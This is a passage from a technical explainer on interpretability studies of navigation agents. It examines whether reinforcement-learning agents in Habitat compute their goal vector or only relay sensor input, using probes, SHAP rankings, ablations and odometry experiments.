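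During the recordings, a human chose the actions while the networks received the camera images and sensor readings and updated their hidden states as usual. This produced 28,000 samples for training the probes and 20,000 for validating them. Each sample pairs a hidden state with facts about that moment from the simulator, such as the distance to the target, the distance from the starting point, or whether the agent could stand at a spot two grid steps straight ahead.

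Having a human drive makes the comparison with untrained agents much fairer, because trained and untrained networks can go through the same episodes. An untrained agent choosing its own actions would move more or less at random and spend most of its time near the start, so its probe would have a narrower range of distances to train on. However, the driver may put the trained networks in situations they would never have reached on their own, for instance by walking away from the goal.

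### Trees as probes

The probes were gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the value of unit 17 is above 0.3. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

Because trees are nonlinear, the choice of coordinates matters less than it does for a linear probe. But such a flexible probe can also compute part of the goal itself, so the experiment needs the untrained networks as a baseline.

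The results for the quantities that matter here were:

| Quantity | Trained agent, sensor on | Untrained agent, sensor on | Sensor replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | decodable | decodable | not decodable |
| Orientation of the target | decodable | decodable | not decodable |
| Distance from the start | decodable | not decodable | not decodable |

The decoding results in the first column don't by themselves show that point-goal agents learn a representation of where their goal is. In the second column, networks with random weights, which simply pass the vector along, do as well on the same test. Dwivedi and colleagues list reachable locations, the visibility of the target and progress from the starting location among the main findings in their abstract, but not the target's distance or direction.

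### What the noise shows

When noise replaced the sensor readings, the target's distance and orientation could no longer be decoded from the hidden state. The camera was still on, so the goal information must have come from the sensor. When the sensor supplied the vector, it was present in the hidden state whether or not the network had been trained. Together, these results support the view that the network relays the sensor's vector.

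The experiment can't show that the trained agents are incapable of keeping track of the goal. If the noise starts at the first step, the agent never receives the goal's location, so even a perfect path integrator would fail because it would have nothing to update. Testing for path integration requires a different experiment, one that gives the agent the goal first and then withdraws the sensor.

A noisy sensor reading is also worse than no reading. With a GRU's gates half open, only 1/32 of the old content is left after five steps, and the rest comes from false readings. Even a network that maintained its own estimate of the goal, and used the sensor to correct it, would shift that estimate towards the false readings.

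In training, the agents received an exact, fresh vector at every step, so a second estimate would have earned them no extra reward. They had also never encountered a noisy sensor. Their failure shows how they behave far outside their training, but not what the same design could learn if the sensor were unreliable from the start.

### Distance from the start

The distance from the starting point, shown in the third row of the table, can be decoded from the trained agents but not from the untrained networks, and no sensor reports it. So the trained agents have something that the untrained ones lack, which may or may not be a computation.

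It could be. At the start of an episode, the supplied vector $v_0$ is the goal's position in the fixed frame. Later on, the agent's distance from its starting point is

$$s_t = \lVert v_0 - R(\theta_t)\,v_t \rVert$$

where $v_t$ is the current goal vector and $\theta_t$ the heading. In the running example, the first reading is (4, 3). After four steps forward and three left turns, the current reading is (4.10, 1.10), and rotating it back by 30° gives (3, 3). The difference is (1, 0), so the agent is 1 m from where it began. A network that did this would have to remember the first reading, keep track of its turns, rotate and subtract. That would be a real computation, although it would use the supplied vector and would not produce a goal vector.

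A much simpler way to estimate the agent's distance from its start is to subtract its current distance to the target from its first. Here that gives 5 − 4.24 = 0.76 m, which is not far off. The estimate is exact if the agent walks straight at its goal, but it can be badly wrong on detours. If the agent walks 4 m ahead before turning left, the target is then 3 m away, so the estimate is 2 m when the true distance from the start is 4 m.

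The shortcut only requires the network to retain an old sensor reading, because the trees can do the subtraction. An untrained GRU loses its first reading within a few steps, but a trained one may keep it longer. This difference alone could explain why start distance is decodable only after training. The current target distance can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks also contain it and their probes still fail.

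Dwivedi and colleagues looked for the responsible units with SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among its inputs. Suppose the probe's average prediction is 2 m and its prediction for one sample is 3 m. Knowing only unit A would move the prediction from the average to 2.6 m, and knowing only unit B would move it to 2.2 m. If A is added first, it gets 0.6 m of credit and B gets the remaining 0.4 m. If B is added first, it gets 0.2 m and A gets 0.8 m. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives A 0.7 m and B 0.3 m. Repeating this over many samples produces a ranking of the units.

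The unit ranked most informative about start distance was almost constant. Its variance was 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, a standard deviation of 0.00007, while a GRU unit can take any value between −1 and 1. Such small variation makes its top ranking puzzling.

Trees split on whether a value is above or below a threshold, so they can separate 0.00010 from 0.00015 as easily as 0.1 from 0.9. The agent's final layer, however, multiplies the unit's value by a weight. With a weight of 1, a typical fluctuation would change an action's score by 0.00007, which has practically no effect on what the agent does. The weight would have to be in the thousands to matter. SHAP ranks units by their importance to the probe, and here the probe seems to rely on a signal that the agent has hardly any way of using.

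It is unclear what the unit tracks, but it may count steps. A unit that starts at zero and gains 0.0000024 at every step of a 100-step episode would have this same variance, and the number of steps so far is a fair guide to how far the agent can be from its start. But a pure step counter should keep counting when the sensor delivers noise, and start distance can no longer be decoded then. So either the noise disrupts the counting or the unit does more than count steps.

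The prediction of start distance seems to depend partly on the sensor, because units that encode the distance to the target also contribute to it. This fits both the shortcut and the full computation, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

A better test would fit the same trees to three numbers (the first target distance, the current distance and the step count) and check whether the hidden state improves on that baseline. If it did, particularly on detours, the case for a computation would be much stronger. Dwivedi and colleagues have released their recorded activations and concepts, along with code for the probes and the SHAP ranking, so others can redo much of the decoding without training an agent.

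The noise condition is more informative about start distance than about the goal. A path integrator can compute how far it has moved from the start without a goal, and the camera images that would help it were still available. If the trained agents had been tracking their own position by sight, their distance from the start might still have been decodable. It wasn't, which suggests that they weren't tracking position this way, although noise on one input can also corrupt a memory that all inputs share.

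Results from other recurrent agents are consistent with this. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examines agents that forage in a large simulated world and are also trained to predict their own position. Without that extra training, a decoder could not recover an agent's position on the map from its hidden state better than chance. The foraging reward alone was apparently not enough to produce a decodable position, even though remembering places would seem useful for foraging. A point-goal agent with an exact sensor has even less need to track its position.

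### Removing units from the hidden state

Decoding does not show whether the agent uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Dwivedi and colleagues ablated selected units and had the agent navigate without them. Removing the 50 units most relevant to start distance reduced the success rate almost to zero.

Six of those 50 units also encode the distance to the target, and removing just these six caused a drastic drop. The label "start-distance units" is therefore misleading, and the result for all 50 does not prove that the agent navigates by its distance from the start. Much of the damage probably comes from losing information about the target, which the agent needs more than it needs to know how far it has come.

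The interpretation of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. If a unit always stays near 0.9, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, so the agent may fail even though it has lost no information. Setting the unit to its average value avoids this problem and would change almost nothing. The choice matters more than usual here because the unit at the top of the list is nearly constant.

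A low success rate also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent scores zero whether it has lost its goal or is spinning on the spot because its memory has stopped working properly. To tell these apart, it helps to measure something that should stay intact. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) has a good example. It studies a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that generates rides to a destination move by move, and identifies a "goal compass", a part of the network's internal activity that encodes the direction to the goal. Removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached the farthest destinations, 18 to 32 moves away, from 94% to 23%. Yet at least 99.5% of moves remained legal at every distance, so the network could still travel but had lost the direction to the goal.

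The same paper then replaces the compass direction with a different one, and the model travels in the imposed direction for all 16 bearings tested. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the compass direction than a drop in performance would be, because damage can make an agent fail in many ways but is unlikely to make it head accurately for a place the experimenter chose.

The compass is also a direction in the network's activity, made up of many units, whereas iSEE ranks units one by one. If a trained agent encoded its starting point across hundreds of units, as a random network does with a goal vector, no single unit would stand out, and a list of top units would miss most of the encoding. SHAP also splits credit between units that duplicate each other, so a unit can rank low merely because it has copies. The ranking comes from episodes in which a human controlled the agent, while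 the success rate after an ablation depends on how the agent drives itself, so the units that matter in one may not matter in the other.

### Using a vector and computing it

Even if the six units hold the distance to the target and the agent can't navigate without it, this would show that the agent uses the supplied vector, but not what computed it.

The simple goal follower that Savva and colleagues tested in Habitat only turns towards the goal and walks. It cannot navigate without its goal vector, so an ablation would show that the vector is indispensable to it. But the follower has no path integration, memory or learning, and acts on a vector that the simulator computes.

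An ablation cuts the connection between the hidden state and the action, but a supplied vector differs from a computed one in how the inputs produce the hidden state. Two agents could have the same final layer, with one receiving (4.10, 1.10) from its sensor and the other computing it from a starting reading of (4, 3) and its own movements. We'd expect removing the units that hold the vector to cause the same severe drop in success in both agents, so observing that drop gives us no reason to favour one explanation over the other.

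Likewise, removing and steering the goal compass shows that the transformer uses it to navigate, but finding out whether the transformer also computed the direction requires checking its inputs. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports a similar ablation on a GRU agent that learns to navigate random mazes. Disturbing the most informative dimensions of the agent's hidden state sharply degrades its navigation. The paper also warns that efficient routes don't conclusively show that a network encodes direction and distance.

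A network can also compute information without using it. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a study of agents that follow spoken-style instructions with the help of a vision-language model, raises the possibility that navigation failures occur because the model encodes the information it needs but does not use it effectively when it selects an action. An ablation would have little effect on such a network, but that would not show that no computation had taken place.

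The probes and ablations in iSEE indicate that the agent receives a goal vector, passes it on and steers by it. If the trained agents also computed their own goal vector, it would have been hard to detect in this experiment, because the sensor always supplied an exact copy when it was on, and the agents had no information about the goal when it was off.

### Later work

No replications of the iSEE experiment seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and one with newer agents and a longer training run would be worthwhile. The closest successor is *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, by Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025). Their robot agent receives a fixed goal, together with odometry (measurements of its own movement) and an estimate of its location. They probe its hidden state, add noise to the odometry and erase its memory. They also use Shapley values, which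 SHAP estimates, to assign credit to whole inputs, whereas iSEE assigned it to single units.

Janny and colleagues train their agent's read-out of the relative goal with the correct answers, so their results don't show whether reward alone would teach a network to compute the goal vector. But their agent has to combine a fixed goal with information about its own movement and position, which the iSEE agents never had to do.

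## Agents that receive the goal and their position separately

Some agents receive the goal's starting coordinates, their own position and their heading as three separate inputs. Their networks are not given a goal vector. To obtain one, a network has to subtract the position from the goal and rotate the result using the heading. In the running example, this turns the goal (4, 3), the position (1, 0) and the heading 30° into the goal vector (4.10, 1.10).

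Neither operation requires memory, because the agent receives all three inputs at every step. This matters because much of the evidence below concerns what an agent remembers.

### Reference, measurement and error

Control theory, which studies how machines regulate themselves, has names for the parts of this calculation. A controller compares a reference (the target value) with a measurement of the current value. The difference is the error, and the controller acts to reduce it. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C has an error of 3 °C, so it turns on the heating. Robots contain many such control loops. *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot in which a neural network selects a speed, software converts it into target speeds for the left and right motors, and an onboard controller adjusts the motors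 to reach and hold those targets.

In control terms, the goal's coordinates are the reference, the agent's position and heading are the measurement, and the goal vector is the error. When the goal vector is supplied, the simulator computes this error outside the network. The DD-PPO network is like a heating switch that receives only the difference between the target and room temperatures, not the temperatures themselves. When the goal and the agent's position are separate inputs, the network may compute the error itself.

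An agent that receives its goal and position separately may compute the difference between them in a form that is hard to recognise. Suppose a heater's power should be twice the difference between the target temperature, 20 degrees, and the room temperature, 17 degrees. One device computes 20 − 17 = 3 and doubles the result. Another doubles both temperatures first and computes 40 − 34 = 6, so it sets the same power without ever computing the 3. Similarly, a navigation network only has to choose among four actions, so it could combine its inputs into scores for those actions without working out the full distance and bearing to the goal.

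### The blind agents of 2023

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known agents with separate inputs in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. To test whether an agent learns to build a map when its design doesn't encourage mapping, they gave it no camera, no mapping module and no training signal besides a reward for navigating.

The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. At each step it receives the goal's coordinates, its position, its heading, its previous action and a cue that indicates when the goal is near. A separate learned layer expands each input into 32 numbers, for a total of 160.

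Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents in 483 scanned buildings for about two billion steps. They tested them on 1,008 episodes in 18 new buildings, with goals 1.2 to 30 m away and a limit of 2,000 actions, four times Habitat's usual limit. The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 0.629. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, succeeded about as often (94.0%) but took much shorter routes, with an SPL of 0.83.

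The blind agents also did better than a Bug algorithm, a hand-written method that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Wijmans and colleagues gave the algorithm an oracle for choosing whether to follow each wall left or right. With this help, it always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 0.46.

### What the simulator still computes

The network in Wijmans and colleagues' agents receives its current position and heading relative to the start, so the LSTM doesn't have to add up its own movements. The sensor measures the change in position and heading between steps, and the software adds up these changes before passing the totals to the network. Wijmans and colleagues describe the agents as sensing only egomotion and compare them to blind mole rats, which find their way by path integration. But the agents' sensors and movements have no noise, so the accumulating errors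 of path integration never arise.

The simulator also computes part of the error. The near-goal cue is

$$\min(\lVert g - p_t \rVert,\ 0.5)$$

where $g$ is the goal and $p_t$ the agent's position. In the running example the goal is 4.24 m away, so the cue is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 until the agent comes within half a metre of the goal, and from there it gives the exact distance. Wijmans and colleagues added it because the agents did not learn to stop reliably without it. This range includes the permitted stopping distance of 0.2 m, so the agent can base its decision to stop entirely on a supplied distance. The cue contains no direction.

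The 2023 agents needed this cue, but the blind version of DD-PPO, which Wijmans and colleagues had trained earlier with a supplied vector, almost always reached the goal without it because its inputs already included the distance. With separate inputs, a network has to detect a difference of 0.2 m between coordinates that can be 20 m or more, and the 2023 agents apparently did not learn to do this precisely enough. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents trained in different buildings with somewhat different rewards.

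With the cue available, a rough goal vector may be enough. The agent only has to get within half a metre of the goal, where it can try moves and keep going when the cue falls. From 10 m away, a directional error of about 3° produces a miss of half a metre. Larger early errors matter little, because the agent receives a new, exact position reading at every step and can correct its course.

### What success in new buildings implies

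The agents' behaviour is good evidence that their networks compare the goal with the position in some way. Every episode has its own coordinate system, which depends on where the agent starts and which way it faces, so the coordinates (4, 3) might refer to a kitchen in one building and a corridor in another. Because nothing outside the network supplies the direction to the goal, an agent can head for the goal in unfamiliar buildings only if its actions depend on how the goal, its position and its heading relate to each other.

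In a companion experiment, Wijmans and colleagues removed this requirement by training the same network in a single building, with coordinates that stayed fixed from one episode to the next. It learned almost perfect routes, with an SPL of about 0.99 in training, but its success rate in a new building was 0%. An agent that steered by a goal vector should have reached at least a few easy goals there. The network probably memorised what to do at each place for each goal, even though it received the same kinds of input as the other agents.

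A network that receives the goal and its position separately would find it hard to succeed in new buildings, with coordinates that change every episode, without comparing the two. High success without these conditions is not enough to show that it compares them. Even under these conditions, success doesn't show how the network makes the comparison. Its hidden state might contain an accurate goal vector, a rough bearing, or only something close to the action scores.

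### Why the agents need memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much the agents depend on memory by recomputing the hidden state at each step from only the last $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k = 1$, the agents had no memory and almost never succeeded. Performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agents walked 89 m on average.

A single observation contains the goal, the position and the heading, which is everything an agent needs to calculate the goal vector, so the failure at $k = 1$ does not show that the agents keep that vector in memory. An agent without memory does lose its record of which walls it has hit and which routes it has tried. The simple goal follower that Savva and colleagues tested had no such record, and it did badly even with a perfect goal vector.

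Part of the collapse is probably an artefact of the test. The agents had trained with an unbroken memory, and resetting it at every step puts the LSTM in a state it normally has only at the start of an episode. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that this takes the agents outside their training conditions. The researchers also trained new agents with a limited memory from the beginning. These did better than the original agents with the same limit, but even 256 steps of memory were not enough to match an unlimited one, so the agents do seem to need a long memory.

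### Memory of the route

The agents have no touch sensor, yet a linear classifier can detect from the hidden state whether the last action led to a collision, with 98% accuracy. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in the LSTM's memory are enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but a classifier that always predicted "no collision" would beat 50% if most actions don't cause collisions.

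No input indicates whether a collision has occurred, so the network has to compare its new position with its previous one, which is no longer among its inputs, and check the result against the action it selected. Collision detection is probably the study's clearest case of a quantity that the network computes, although Wijmans and colleagues report no untrained-network control for it. However, this computation compares two position measurements and does not involve the goal.

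Another decoder predicts the displacement from the agent's current position to its position a given number of steps earlier. At 100 steps back, its average error is 1.0 m, compared with a chance level of 3.2 m, which Wijmans and colleagues obtained by training decoders on hidden states from the wrong episodes. The current inputs don't include the position 100 steps ago, so the agent must have retained something about its route.

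The chance level makes the memory look somewhat better than it is, because a hidden state from the wrong episode gives the decoder neither the agent's past position nor its current one. At step 100, for instance, the position 100 steps earlier is the starting point, so the correct answer is the current position with its signs reversed. A network could provide this by relaying its position input, without remembering anything. Conditional probing, with the current inputs as the baseline, would separate the contribution of memory from that of the position input.

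The memory is also selective. The decoder makes larger errors about excursions, detours that loop back to roughly where they began. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 episodes by hand and found at least one excursion in 62% of them, with an average length of 101 steps. They conclude that the agents forget excursions because these detours don't help them reach the goal.

Another decoder uses the agent's final hidden state to predict a floor plan of the walkable space within 2.5 m of the places the agent visited. Predictions are scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area marked walkable in both the predicted and true plans divided by the area marked walkable in at least one of them. The average IoU was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks. Because the untrained networks also received position readings, relaying the latest position can't explain the gap.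 The decoder often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues point out that such guesses also depend on what the decoder has learned about typical buildings.

### The probe agents

In the study's best-known experiment, one agent reaches its goal, and then a second agent of the same design, called a probe, navigates from the same starting point to the same goal. The probe starts with the first agent's final hidden state as its memory. Wijmans and colleagues train the probe separately, without affecting the first agent.

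The probe agents had an SPL of 0.85, compared with 0.629 for the first agents. The transplanted memory accounts for about 13 points of this 22-point difference, because probe agents scored only about 0.72 when they started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. Some of the remaining difference arises because the probe agents' score leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. Leaving out those episodes would by itself raise the first agents' SPL to about 0.66.

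Probe agents given a trained memory skipped many of the first agents' excursions and took shortcuts through spaces that the first agents had never entered. In episodes where the first agent had taken a worse route than average, the probe agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path. The memory helped just as much when the probe agent had to walk from the goal back to the start. The control with untrained memories shows that the ability to store such information comes from training.

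These experiments don't test the current goal vector. The probe agents receive the goal, their position and their heading at every step, so they don't need to find the goal vector in the transplanted memory. The floor plans and the transplants both use the first agent's final hidden state. By then, a successful agent is within 0.2 m of its goal, so its current goal vector is almost zero. The past-position decoder works in the middle of a route, but it predicts where the agent has been, not where the goal is.

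### Navigation from memory alone

An experiment in the appendix, headed "Navigation from memory alone", comes closer to the question. Wijmans and colleagues again gave a probe agent the first agent's final memory, but set the GPS+Compass readings to zero. The probe agent still received its own previous action at each step. Every action has a fixed effect unless the agent hits something, so in open space the previous action is enough to apply the update rule for the goal vector.

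The probe agents often succeeded on routes of up to about 5 m. A 5 m route takes at least 20 forward steps, plus up to 18 turns if the agent starts facing the wrong way. To arrive within 0.2 m of the goal after this many actions, the probe agents must have kept track of their progress somehow.

The probe agent was a new network trained for this condition. Wijmans and colleagues scaled the reward for progress by the length of the route and added a reward for turning towards the shortest path, because the probe agents otherwise had trouble learning to turn around for the walk back. The result shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information for a suitably trained network to navigate a short distance, but it doesn't show that the first agent updates a goal vector. That agent always had an exact position sensor, so it didn't need to learn to work from its actions alone.

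The memory may not have to contain very much, either. Suppose the first agent finishes at (4, 3) with a heading of 30°, and the probe agent has to return to the start, which is the origin of their shared coordinates. The start is then 4.96 m behind the agent and 0.60 m to its right:

$$R(-30^\circ)\,\big((0,0) - (4,3)\big) = (-4.96,\ -0.60)$$

The first agent's last inputs included the position and heading used in this calculation, so even a network that only relayed its inputs would give the probe agent what it needs to begin. Wijmans and colleagues report this experiment only for memories from trained networks, and it is unclear whether an untrained network's memory would work as well.

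The probe agent could also follow a fixed plan instead of updating a vector. In this example, it could turn right about 17 times and walk forward about 20 times, which only requires counting. Wijmans and colleagues found the walk back easier than the walk to the goal. They explain that the agent can make progress on the way back by turning around and going forward. On the way out, its initial heading doesn't indicate which way to go.

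Wijmans and colleagues write in general terms that the probe agent has only the memory and its previous action, but in the detailed procedure they list only the GPS+Compass as set to zero. They don't mention the goal's coordinates or the near-goal cue, so it is unclear whether the probe agent receives either.

Removing the goal's coordinates from the probe agent's input matters only on the way out. If the agent still receives them, for example as (4, 3), it doesn't have to find the destination in the memory. On the way back, the destination is the origin, so its coordinates are zero even if they aren't removed.

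The cue could matter more, depending on how the software calculates it. If the software uses the agent's true position, the cue still gives the exact distance over the last half metre, so the probe agent gets outside help with stopping, which the original agents couldn't learn by themselves. If the software uses the zeroed reading, the cue never changes during an episode and doesn't help.

### Agents with a camera

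Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode floor plans from a DD-PPO agent with a depth camera, with mixed results. The untrained network scored higher than the trained one on IoU (42.9% against 40.1%). The trained network scored higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on walkable and non-walkable cells (61.8% against 53.1%).

The two scores can disagree because they weight mistakes differently. If 43% of the cells are walkable, a decoder that marks every cell as walkable has an IoU of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level. The untrained network's scores are close to this pattern, so its higher IoU may not reflect any information about the building.

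Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents only learn to build maps when the task has no trivial solution, and that the camera may provide one. This is plausible, but besides having a camera, the DD-PPO agent receives a supplied goal vector, whereas the blind agents receive the goal and their position separately. The experiment can't show which of these differences makes the floor plans harder to decode. An agent with a camera and separate goal and position inputs would be a better comparison. The shortcut experiment can't settle this either, because sighted agents' routes are already so short that a probe agent could hardly improve on them.

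*Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2023) built on the blind-agent study by using a blind helper, the "mole", to train a sighted agent. Every 3 m along a route, the helper receives the sighted agent's hidden state. It has to reach subgoals 3 to 5 m away using only this memory, the subgoal and its own previous actions. The helper's errors are also used to train the sighted agent's memory, whereas the probe agents of Wijmans and colleagues had no effect on the agent they drew on.

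In this design, the sighted agent's memory receives images and previous actions but not the goal, which enters only at the layer that chooses actions, so the memory can't relay a goal vector. Bono and colleagues define the helper's subgoal as fixed from step to step, so the helper has to use its own actions to work out where the subgoal now lies relative to itself. The reported success rates are for the sighted agent and don't measure how accurately the helper does this.

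Bono and colleagues have indirect evidence about the form of the memory. When the helper started with a copy of the sighted agent's memory, which it could then change, the sighted agent went on to succeed in 95.5% of episodes, compared with 92.8% when the helper received the memory as a fixed input at every step. They suspect that the memory is egocentric, meaning that it stores places relative to the agent's own position and heading and needs an update after every move. In a noisy simulation, the fixed input did better than the copy, with 90.9% success compared with 80.7%. They see this as further support, because noisy movements would disturb such updates. But the noise also affected the camera images, and success rates don't measure the memory directly.

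Bono and colleagues' results show that a floor plan with a higher IoU isn't always better for planning routes. The floor plans decoded from an agent trained only by reinforcement learning had a higher IoU than those from the agent trained with the helper (31.0% against 19.8%), but routes planned on them succeeded less often (37.9% against 66.5%). A floor plan can match the true one well overall even if it wrongly shows a wall across the only doorway.

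### Training a network to output the goal vector

A more direct way to get a computed vector is to train the network to produce one, as Bono and colleagues did in their 2024 paper on real robots. They don't update the goal's coordinates as the robot moves, which "requires the agent to learn this update itself".

Besides the fixed goal, the camera image and laser distance readings, their network receives two estimates of the robot's position and heading. One comes from the wheels, arrives at every step and slowly drifts. The other comes from matching laser readings to an existing map. It doesn't drift, but it is less precise from one reading to the next, and in training it arrives only every 8 to 12 steps. The network has to combine the two, so memory is useful for computing the goal vector. Memory wasn't useful for this in the blind agents, because their sensor was exact.

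An extra output layer predicts the current goal vector from the hidden state. During training, the simulator corrects this prediction using the robot's true position. The goal vector can therefore be decoded because the network was trained to predict it, but the network can't simply copy it, since no input contains it. This shows that a recurrent network can learn to do the subtraction and rotation on imperfect inputs when trained on the correct answers. The blind agents were trained only with a reward, so we can't assume that their hidden states also contain the goal vector. The robot agent that Janny and colleagues examined in 2025 has an output layer trained in the same way.

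*LoGoPlanner* (2025) builds the calculation even more explicitly into the agent. Its network estimates its own position from a history of colour and depth images and uses it to convert the goal's fixed coordinates into the robot's current frame. At each step it maintains the estimated position, the relative goal and a 3D model of its surroundings. The designers of such a system choose where the goal vector is represented, so they know where to find it.

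The question is still open for agents that learn from reward alone. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have probed the blind agents, or similar ones, for their current goal vector. The experiment would not be difficult, requiring only hidden states from the middle of each route, the same recordings from an untrained network, and a baseline probe that receives the goal, position and heading and can multiply them.

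## Keeping track of the goal without a position sensor

Some agents receive the goal's coordinates at the start and never receive a position reading. The software may repeat these coordinates unchanged at every step, but no input contains the current goal vector or the position and heading needed to calculate it.

The agent therefore has to do path integration, updating its estimate of the goal's relative position after every movement. It can't rely on its actions alone to tell how far it has moved, because walls can block it and its wheels can slip. The camera helps with this, since the agent probably hasn't moved if the picture hardly changes after a forward action. But the goal is only a pair of coordinates, with nothing in the building to mark it, so the agent can't see that it has arrived and has to stop where it estimates the goal to be.

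### How the errors grow

If the agent counts one blocked forward step as a real one, its estimate is off by 0.25 m, which is already more than the permitted stopping distance of 0.2 m. Heading errors do more damage, because they create new position errors for as long as the agent keeps walking. An agent that misjudges a turn by 5° and then walks 10 m in a straight line ends up

$$2 \times 10 \times \sin(2.5^\circ) \approx 0.87 \text{ m}$$

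from where it believes it is, over four times the permitted distance.

More generally, suppose the agent walks $n$ steps of length $d$ and makes a small heading error $\varepsilon_k$, in radians, at step $k$. Its sideways error at the end is roughly

$$d\sum_{k=1}^{n}(n-k+1)\,\varepsilon_k$$

Over $n$ steps, an error at the first step counts $n$ times and an error at the last step counts once. If the agent makes the same error at every step, the sum grows with the square of the distance. Over 10 m, or forty steps, an error of half a degree per step adds up to about 1.8 m. If the errors are equally likely to go left or right, they partly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.3 m. A small constant bias can therefore produce a larger total error than a much larger random error at each step.

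### What agents learn from reward alone

In DD-PPO, Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent with a colour camera and no GPS+Compass. Its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion, compared with 0.929 for a colour-camera agent with the sensor. They described navigation without the sensor as an open problem.

Even an SPL of 0.15 is evidence that the agent tracked its goal. SPL can't exceed the success rate, so the agent must have succeeded in at least 15% of episodes. A circle with a radius of 0.2 m around the goal covers about 0.13 m², or 0.25% of a 50 m² flat, so an agent that had lost track of its goal would rarely stop there by chance. In the successful episodes, its actions must have depended on some record of how far it had travelled and in which direction. On a short, open route, it could succeed by turning towards the goal and counting forward steps, so that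 record needn't have been a goal vector.

The low score of the agent trained without the sensor shows only that its training run did not teach accurate tracking. An agent trained with the sensor has different weights and faced an easier learning problem, and it might have learned some tracking as a by-product or none at all. Finding out would require testing that agent, for example by removing the sensor partway through an episode.

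SPL also hides how close the failures were. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, introduced a more forgiving score, SoftSPL, which replaces success with the fraction of the starting distance that the agent has covered:

$$\text{SoftSPL} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{end}}}{d_{\text{start}}}\right)\frac{\ell}{\max(a,\ \ell)}$$

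Here $d_{\text{start}}$ and $d_{\text{end}}$ are the walking distances to the goal at the start and end of an episode, and $\ell$ and $a$ are the lengths of the shortest path and the agent's path, as in SPL. An agent that takes the direct route to a goal 5 m away but stops 1 m short gets an SPL of 0 and a SoftSPL of 0.8.

Datta and colleagues trained an agent on the fixed goal, the camera and its previous action, without a position sensor. Its movements were perfectly reliable. It succeeded in 9.9% of episodes, but its SoftSPL was 0.726, compared with 0.865 for an agent with exact position readings. On average it stopped 1.57 m from the goal. Reward alone apparently taught the network to track its goal roughly, but not accurately enough to stop in the right place.

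SoftSPL is a lenient measure of tracking, though, because in an open room an agent can score well by setting off in the right direction and stopping after roughly the right number of steps. The network also had the advantage of starting with image-processing layers from an agent that had trained with exact position readings for 2.5 billion steps.

### Odometry modules that supply a new vector

One remedy is to have a separate network estimate the agent's movement from camera images, which is called visual odometry. This network typically receives the images from before and after an action and predicts the change in position and heading. Ordinary code then applies the update rule to the previous goal vector and passes the result to the navigation network, or policy.

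In this arrangement, the agent computes its goal vector outside the policy. The policy receives the vector at every step, as it would from a GPS+Compass, except that this vector contains errors. A probe on the policy's hidden state could detect a copy of the odometry module's estimate.

Datta and colleagues trained their module on 72,000 pairs of depth images from 72 buildings, labelled with the true movement. They then froze the module and trained a policy on its estimates. With reliable movements, the agent succeeded in 53.5% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.508, compared with 94.8% and 0.866 for an agent with exact position readings. In many of the failures, the agent stopped too early because the estimate wrongly placed it at the goal.

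A dead-reckoning baseline, which assumes that every forward action moves the agent exactly 0.25 m and every turn is exactly 10°, succeeded in only 31.1% of episodes. The test had no movement noise, so the assumption was wrong only when the agent collided with something, but those collisions were enough to make most episodes fail.

Dead reckoning did even worse with realistic noise, succeeding in 2.3% of episodes. The noise came from measurements on the LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and changed the heading by 0.008 radians on average with each forward step. That is almost the half-degree of the earlier example, so the position error could exceed 1.5 m over 10 m if the heading always drifted in the same direction. The agent with the learned module succeeded in only 6.0% of episodes, even after retraining on noisy movements.

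The noisy test shows that the tracking took place in the odometry module. When Datta and colleagues moved the trained agent into the noisy setting, its SoftSPL fell from 0.813 to 0.280. Retraining the odometry module while leaving the policy's weights unchanged raised it to 0.494.

Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, made the module more accurate. They used the Habitat challenge setting, which has noisy movements, noisy cameras, 30° turns and a success distance of 0.36 m. Their module uses colour and depth images and has separate networks for forward steps, left turns and right turns, because each movement produces a different pattern of error. Using separate networks raised success on the validation episodes from 68% to 75%.

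They also used the fact that a movement followed by its reverse brings the agent back to where it began. If the module sees two images in order and then in reverse order, its two estimates should cancel:

$$\hat\theta + \hat\theta' = 0, \qquad \hat\xi + \hat R\,\hat\xi' = 0$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated turn, $\hat\xi$ is the estimated shift in position, and $\hat R$ is the rotation by $\hat\theta$. Primes mark the estimates for the reversed pair. Training penalises any departure from zero, and this penalty raised the success rate by another two points.

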